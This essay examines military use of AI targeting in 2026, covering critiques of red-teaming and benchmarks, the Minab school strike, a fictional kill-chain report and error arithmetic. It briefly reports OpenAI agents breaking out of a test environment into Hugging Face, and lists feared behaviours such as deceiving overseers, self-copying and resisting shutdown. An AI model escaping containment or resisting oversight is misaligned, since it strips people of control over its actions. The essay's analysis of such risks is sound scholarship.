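The Pentagon checks its equipment through test and evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Testers try a new system in simulations and war games, and finally with live forces, before it enters service, and they keep testing it afterwards. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers offer two weak substitutes for this process, red-teaming and general benchmarks.

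In 2023, Khlaaf objected that what AI developers call red-teaming is closer to stress testing. Engineers run stress tests by trying extreme inputs to find unknown ways a system can fail. The new paper adds that they can judge the results only if they know what the system is for. For example, a place-name error that would be harmless in a travel guide may kill people in a strike request.

Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models. Khlaaf and Myers West repeat Khlaaf's comparison with aviation, where a type certificate covers only one aircraft design. A model's score on puzzles is likewise no substitute for checking that it is fit for military reconnaissance. One of their examples from Gaza illustrates the problem, although it doesn't involve a foundation model. The Israeli military estimated how many civilians were in an area from the number of phones connected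 to nearby cell towers. Even a perfect count of the phones would miss children who didn't have one.

They were less careful about the models' limits. Their claim that deep neural networks "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution" is out of date, since models now solve research problems whose answers were not in any training data. But success at mathematics is little evidence that models would be reliable in a confused battle.

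The paper also criticizes capability evaluations, which test what a model can do in general. In April 2026 Khlaaf doubted Anthropic's account of its Mythos model's hacking abilities. According to the AI Now Institute, she pointed out that the company had given no false-positive rates or comparison with existing security tools, and that its limits on access kept independent experts from checking its account. Those complaints were fair, but a general test can reveal a danger even without such figures.

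Suppose testers find that a model can take over a simulated company network on every attempt. They have found a real hazard by testing a general ability, and false positives matter little because the model either takes over the network or doesn't. But if they switched off the model's safeguards and nobody was defending the network, the result doesn't show how likely an attack on a particular defended network is to succeed. Safety engineers need to know both the hazard and the likelihood of a successful attack, and Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability evaluations can be useful when combined with systematic safety thinking.

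### Are human analysts the right baseline?

Khlaaf and Myers West reject outright the comparison between AI and human error rates, which a military buyer might use to argue that none of these thresholds matters if the model makes fewer mistakes than people do. They argue that AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people, and that researchers on self-driving cars have already seen companies use flawed statistics about human performance to excuse unreliable software.

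*Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023), from RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the military, shows what may be lost if armies follow them. It lists strikes in which people made terrible mistakes without a foundation model, including the drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 and a strike on a wedding procession in Yemen. A military spokesman had blamed such errors on misinterpretation, confirmation bias and incomplete information. The paper suggests that a model could compare a proposed strike with past data and point out what the analysts had overlooked, while people kept the final decision.

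The RAND article contains no experiment, so it establishes only that the comparison between analysts with and without a model matters. Suppose analysts wrongly identify 4% of targets when working alone and 2% when using a model. Both rates fall short of SIL 2, but banning the model for that reason would be strange if everything else stayed the same.

A model that halved the error rate would probably change other things too. If it let a unit go from 100 strikes to 1,000, wrong strikes would rise from 4 to 20 even as the error rate fell from 4% to 2%. A model may also repeat one mistake across hundreds of targets, whereas different analysts would make different mistakes. These are good reasons not to rely on the human error rate alone, but they don't justify leaving it out. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and judging what is feasible means comparing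 the available methods. An army would need to test analysts with and without the model, count the total harm, and apply an absolute limit as well.

### The Pentagon buys four models

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Two months earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a cut of about half to the office that independently tests whether new weapons work in realistic conditions.

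Khlaaf told DefenseScoop, a military technology news site, that the cut "speaks for itself" and that proper testing normally takes much longer than the four awards had allowed. Based on published evaluations, she thought the models would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military systems. This is consistent with her distrust of benchmarks, because a poor result on a general test can count against a model even if a good result doesn't prove it fit for a particular use.

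She accepted that experiments and research projects might not need a full assessment, but objected that the Pentagon had announced the contracts as a way to address "critical national security challenges". Signing a contract doesn't put a model into a targeting cell, and testing can follow, but there would be only half as many independent testers to do it.

Khlaaf's best example was xAI's Grok, which had just praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". She attributed this to xAI's change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. A supplier that can change a model's behaviour this way can also invalidate all earlier tests. The military could guard against that by controlling the instructions itself and freezing the version it has tested, but then it couldn't use the supplier's improvements until someone had tested them.

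### Extinction and falsifiability

The dispute reached a much larger public in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

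Khlaaf called such warnings "fear-mongering" and said that low reliability in life-or-death uses worried her far more. She told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they resemble religious arguments: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." A writer for Fortune (2026) also complained that Coxon had offered no proof and no project that anyone could shut down. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* had made the same charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. It pointed out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

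*Facing ai extinction* (2023), published in New Scientist, gave an answer from people who take the risk seriously. It argued that no safe experiment can settle whether an AI system will kill everyone, so anyone who demands that kind of proof can only get it too late. Nuclear engineering had the same difficulty. In 1975 a government study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The engineers broke the accident into steps and estimated the probability of each from evidence about pumps, valves and operators.

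Researchers can do something similar for AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists the routes that worry them, including systems that deceive their overseers, copy themselves and resist being shut down. Each of those abilities can be tested. In the essay *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026), the physicist Davila Montenegro asks forecasters to define the event, argue for every step towards it and state which observations would change their minds. A RAND scientist writing in Scientific American described a hypothesis of this kind, that no scenario exists in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One convincing scenario would refute it, but would show only that extinction is possible, not how likely it is.

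Khlaaf's demand is therefore reasonable for the steps but too strict for the final event. It is also hard to reconcile with her own rule for military suppliers, who must show that a system is safe before anyone has to show that it is dangerous. Hubinger's figure of 10% in ten years is about 1% a year for every person alive, a hundred times Starr's upper limit. Even a chance of one in a thousand per decade would reach that limit. Nobody has measured the risk or shown that it is below the limit.

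One incident shows how much the two sides' evidence overlaps. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Khlaaf blamed a badly specified task and an environment that was never properly sealed, and said ordinary security engineering would have stopped the agents well before they reached the company's data. She may well be right about the cause, but a safety engineer would record both the missing barrier and the fact that the agents went through the gap. Alignment researchers are worried about the second finding.

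### Who should write the rules

There is much less disagreement about self-regulation. In an opinion article in Nature on 22 September, Khlaaf argued that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as airlines and banks do. Two weeks earlier, she told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes".

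The companies want a bigger role in setting safety standards. Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for standards that the industry would develop alongside government oversight, according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026). DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had proposed a body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer who now runs research at an AI safety non-profit, understood the practical case but wanted a clear plan for moving beyond a voluntary system (Fortune, 2026). Thomas would let the industry write binding rules under government supervision.

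In 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West treated "AI safety" advocates as allies of the companies. Khlaaf's colleague Amba Kak said in September 2026 that doomsday warnings let companies present themselves as the only people able to solve the problem. This criticism fits some executives, but not Coxon, who accused both of his former employers of irresponsibility, or Bengio, who wants outside rules for much the same reason as Khlaaf.

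Her comparison with aviation also needs qualifying, because the American regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of those aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. An outside regulator needs its own engineers and access to the evidence. Access is especially hard to get for military AI because, as Khlaaf and Myers West noted, companies keep the details of their models secret and armies classify how they use them.

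## 2026: AI in the Iran war and "Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain"

American targeting teams were already using a commercial language model when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. At the time, the Pentagon was in an open dispute with the company that made the model.

### Anthropic, Maven and the red lines

Anthropic forbids the military use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and for lethal weapons that work without a person's decision. Tension with the Pentagon grew after reports that American forces had used Claude in a raid on Venezuela in January, and Anthropic refused to remove the limits. On 5 March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), although the military reportedly kept using Claude in the bombing of Iran. The supply-chain danger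 described in *Mind the Gap* was that an enemy might corrupt a model, whereas the Pentagon used the term in a dispute over what its supplier would allow.

The targeting teams used Claude through the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven's vision algorithms find and track possible targets in satellite images, video and radar, and Palantir's system combines the results for officers. Gadget Review's *200 Groups Demand Ban on AI in Military Kill Chains* relays reports that the system, with Claude as a "reasoning mechanism", identified more than 1,000 targets in Iran in about 24 hours.

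Khlaaf argued that the dispute over Anthropic's red lines distracted from whether the models were accurate enough for targeting. Neither red line barred Claude from recommending targets to an officer. In a news story that AI Now excerpted under the title *U.S. military is using AI to help plan Iran air attacks*, she said that speed was "really a cover for indiscriminate targeting" given how inaccurate the models were.

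She had found a real gap in the case for the limit on weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had defended the limit partly by saying that current models were not reliable enough to fire without a person. If so, somebody should also show that they are reliable enough to advise a person who has little time to check. The limit is still worth having, because an officer who makes the decision can at least refuse.

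### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, at least twice. Sources differ on how many people died, partly because the lowest figure covers only children. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that 123 children died. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* puts the toll at 175 to 180, most of them girls between seven and twelve.

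The cause is less clear. Outlook India says Pentagon investigators blamed outdated intelligence, stale satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played, if any. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

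Bloomberg's report and Palantir's denial could both be true. If a military database still listed the school as part of an Iranian base, Maven could have recommended it while working as specified. A safety engineer would still call that a validation failure of the system, even though the bad data came from elsewhere. The same outdated record might also have misled an analyst working without AI. Nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether the software made the mistake more likely, or whether Claude was involved.

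US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, has since tightened its procedures and begun to use more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That could help if the second system uses newer images, but it will probably confirm the mistake if it relies on the same old database.

### Six stages of a fictional strike

AI Now and Airwars published *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* on 28 July 2026. It is an illustrated story about a fictional war between two neighbouring countries, and its kill chain is a composite that isn't based on any particular army's. Antipov (2026) explains in *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге* that the authors chose fiction because real systems are secret. But the authors say advanced militaries already use all the kinds of AI in the story, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

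The chain begins with data gathering. Algorithms scan satellite images for anything unusual and flag twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Some of these algorithms are autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and rebuild ordinary images. They rebuild unfamiliar scenes badly, so an image with a large error is flagged. This method detects change, but change is a poor indicator of hostility, since a food delivery would also bring trucks to an empty building.

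The army tracks every phone that enters the site. A large language model translates a text sent from one phone, and the words "launching soon" trigger an emergency protocol. The analyst can see the original but cannot read the dialect, and the duty translator is away. The Israeli case in which "payment" became "payload", which Khlaaf attributes to an Associated Press investigation, was a similar error.

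Identification relies on a risk score. The phone is registered to Christo, a 30-year-old man, and the system rates him seven out of ten, just enough to classify him as an enemy soldier. The score is based on his online contacts with members of the opposing army (about 20% of his Instagram followers and 30% of his Facebook connections), six phone calls to members, and three trips near a base. The scoring uses decision trees, which sort people by a series of questions, and random forests, which combine the answers of many such trees. *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* warns that these methods often classify civilians as combatants. The analyst has three minutes, skips some of the evidence and confirms the score.

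At the selection stage, a drone's vision software detects four people loading what it labels large boxes or crates. It classifies the people as military-aged males based on their size and gait. The software uses convolutional neural networks, which identify visual patterns such as edges and shapes and perform poorly in unfamiliar light or settings. The analyst urges a strike before the trucks leave.

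During the strike itself, drones may use recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence of readings and can follow moving targets. Antipov reports that jamming and the loss of GPS can make them less reliable. Moffett (2026) reports in *Faster, not wiser* that Russian drones that their operators could no longer control attacked Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. Their developers had trained them to find fuel canisters. One miscalculated its path and exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing all of them. Moffett calls this the first reported case of autonomous weapons used against civilians.

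In the last stage, assessment, AI helps to estimate the damage. A mistake here can hide earlier mistakes, and a military may not record which strikes used AI. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. CENTCOM's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to find threats. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the US military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that it was used in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes its technology chief had described. Traceability should make it possible to tell whether a strike used AI, and without that information nobody can calculate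 how often AI-assisted strikes go wrong.

Most of the algorithms in the story are older and narrower than foundation models. Large language models translate and read the social media posts, while other methods score Christo and recognise the trucks. The story is therefore an argument about automated targeting in general, and only partly about products like Claude. Because the story is fiction, it can show how a mistake might pass from one stage to the next, but not how often that happens.

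### How errors combine

Suppose each of the five stages before assessment is right 90% of the time, and that mistakes at one stage have nothing to do with mistakes at another. The chance that all five are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

or 59%. That doesn't mean 41% of strikes would hit the wrong people. Some mistakes are harmless, and a later stage may catch others. The calculation shows only that five fairly good components can make a much less reliable whole.

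Real stages are not independent either, because each uses what the one before it produced. If their mistakes tend to occur together, more operations will finish without a mistake. But later stages will be worse at catching earlier errors, and a target may look well supported when all the evidence rests on one bad translation.

A separate problem arises when an army searches a whole population for a small number of combatants. Suppose that 1% of a million people, or 10,000, are combatants. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity correctly flags 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags 10% of the civilians. It therefore flags 9,000 combatants and 99,000 civilians. Although the classifier is "90% accurate", only about 8% of the 108,000 people it flags are combatants.

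Further checks can change this a great deal. The table shows what happens if everyone on the list has to pass another check that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently.

| Checks in total | Combatants on the list | Civilians on the list | Share who are combatants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8% |
| 2 | 8,100 | 9,900 | 45% |
| 3 | 7,290 | 990 | 88% |

Even after three checks, the list still includes 990 civilians, and the army has missed 27% of the combatants. If the second check repeated every error of the first, the share would stay at 8%.

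Independent evidence is hard to get. If Christo has a brother in the opposing army, that could explain the phone calls, the online contacts and the trips to the base. The results of three algorithms would then look like separate confirmation when they all reflect the same innocent fact. A better check would use a different kind of evidence, such as the judgment of a translator who reads the original message without seeing the score.

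The 8% also depends heavily on where the army uses the classifier. If half the people at a site were combatants, the same classifier would be right about 90% of those it flagged. Commanders often have other reasons to suspect a place before they look at individuals, so the million-person example is more a warning about mass screening than a description of every strike.

### What the person at the end can check

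Commanders usually answer such worries by pointing to the officer who approves the target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads CENTCOM, said that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a clip that Democracy Now! played. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that other commanders have said the same. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision in Minab. He may well be right, but if so, the school shows how little protection human approval can provide.

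Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who co-wrote the kill-chain report, told Antipov's readers why. Other algorithms have already collected, filtered, translated and classified the evidence, so the officer does not judge it in raw form. Automation bias makes the problem worse. Someone who can't read the message and has three minutes to decide has little choice but to trust the translation.

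According to Antipov, the report also repeats a claim from a recent book on American military AI. The claim is that in some operations, people took a direct part in only two of the six stages and partly supervised a third, while the other three ran automatically. The book is probably *Project Maven* by the journalist Katrina Manson, who discussed it with Bateman in March in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The claim is compatible with what Cooper said, because it covers only some operations and the two stages could include the decision to fire.

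Whether people can seriously review targeting decisions depends more on how fast commanders choose to go than on the number of stages. The former head of the US agency that runs Maven said the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, and that a team of 20 had outperformed the 2,000-person cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people reviewed 1,000 decisions in an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If they took 24 hours with the same software, each would get almost half an hour.

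Armies could measure whether their reviewers catch mistakes. Airport security software already inserts pictures of fake weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice. A targeting unit could include false targets in training and count how many its officers approve. Publishing the share of false targets they rejected would be better evidence of human control than an assurance that a human is present.

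### How accurate are the models?

Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that the systems' "baseline accuracy and reliability is 30 to 60%", which she said was not really different from indiscriminate targeting. She did not name a model, task or test. She has also put accuracy at about 50%, and that figure has no traceable source either.

The range resembles older figures for Maven. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven, whose score fell below 30% in snow. Airwars also says accuracy can drop below 30% in deserts. If Khlaaf had these figures in mind, they describe an earlier vision system that looked for objects. They don't measure how well a language model translates a message or ranks targets, and Maven has had more than two years to improve since then.

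A single range for "accuracy" is also of limited use, because the word could mean the share of tanks that the software finds or the share of its alerts that are right. If 30% to 60% of alerts were right, between 40 and 70 of every 100 targets would be wrong. Attacking them all would be appalling, although the system would still be far better than choosing at random from a population with 1% combatants. Lawyers also ask whether the attacker aims at a specific military target and takes feasible precautions. An army that knew its system was wrong half the time and bombed without checking would have a very weak legal defence.

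Khlaaf's case would be stronger without the number. The military hasn't published error rates for the tasks that matter, and under the rule she learned in nuclear engineering, the supplier has to provide them.

### Mathematics and unfamiliar situations

In the same interview, Khlaaf repeated the claim from her 2025 paper that AI "doesn't really understand anything beyond what it's trained on". The clearest counterexamples since then have come from mathematics. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answer to a hard task. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years said the proof introduces a completely new construction. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof behind *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic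 APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026), which overturned two standard assumptions about how fast certain problems can be solved.

This success does not carry over easily to war, mainly because mathematicians can check a proof. A model that finds a proof once in every hundred attempts will almost certainly find it within a thousand, and a proof checker can discard the failures. An analyst with ten translations of one intercepted message has no such checker. A mathematical problem also states everything the solver needs to know, while in war much of the information is missing and the enemy is trying to deceive those who collect it.

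A targeting officer also needs to know how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary conditions, such as snow and desert, where Maven did much worse.

### Responses

Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, stress that armies also use AI for many tasks other than targeting. This is a fair correction to coverage that seems to treat all military AI as targeting software. A mistake in a supply forecast, for example, rarely kills anyone directly.

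Human Rights Watch has called for a moratorium. More than 200 groups, led by Access Now and Amnesty International, went further and demanded that governments and companies immediately stop using AI in kill chains, according to Gadget Review. A halt would remove the risk of automated mistakes, but also systems that might warn an officer about a school. The groups could reply that no army has shown its tools do this reliably. Academics writing for Newcastle University (2026) worried instead that AI could make it easier or cheaper to go to war. More accurate AI would not solve that problem and might make it worse.

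After Minab, members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary to ask how far the military had used AI in the strikes. On 16 September, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Any bill on the subject that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.
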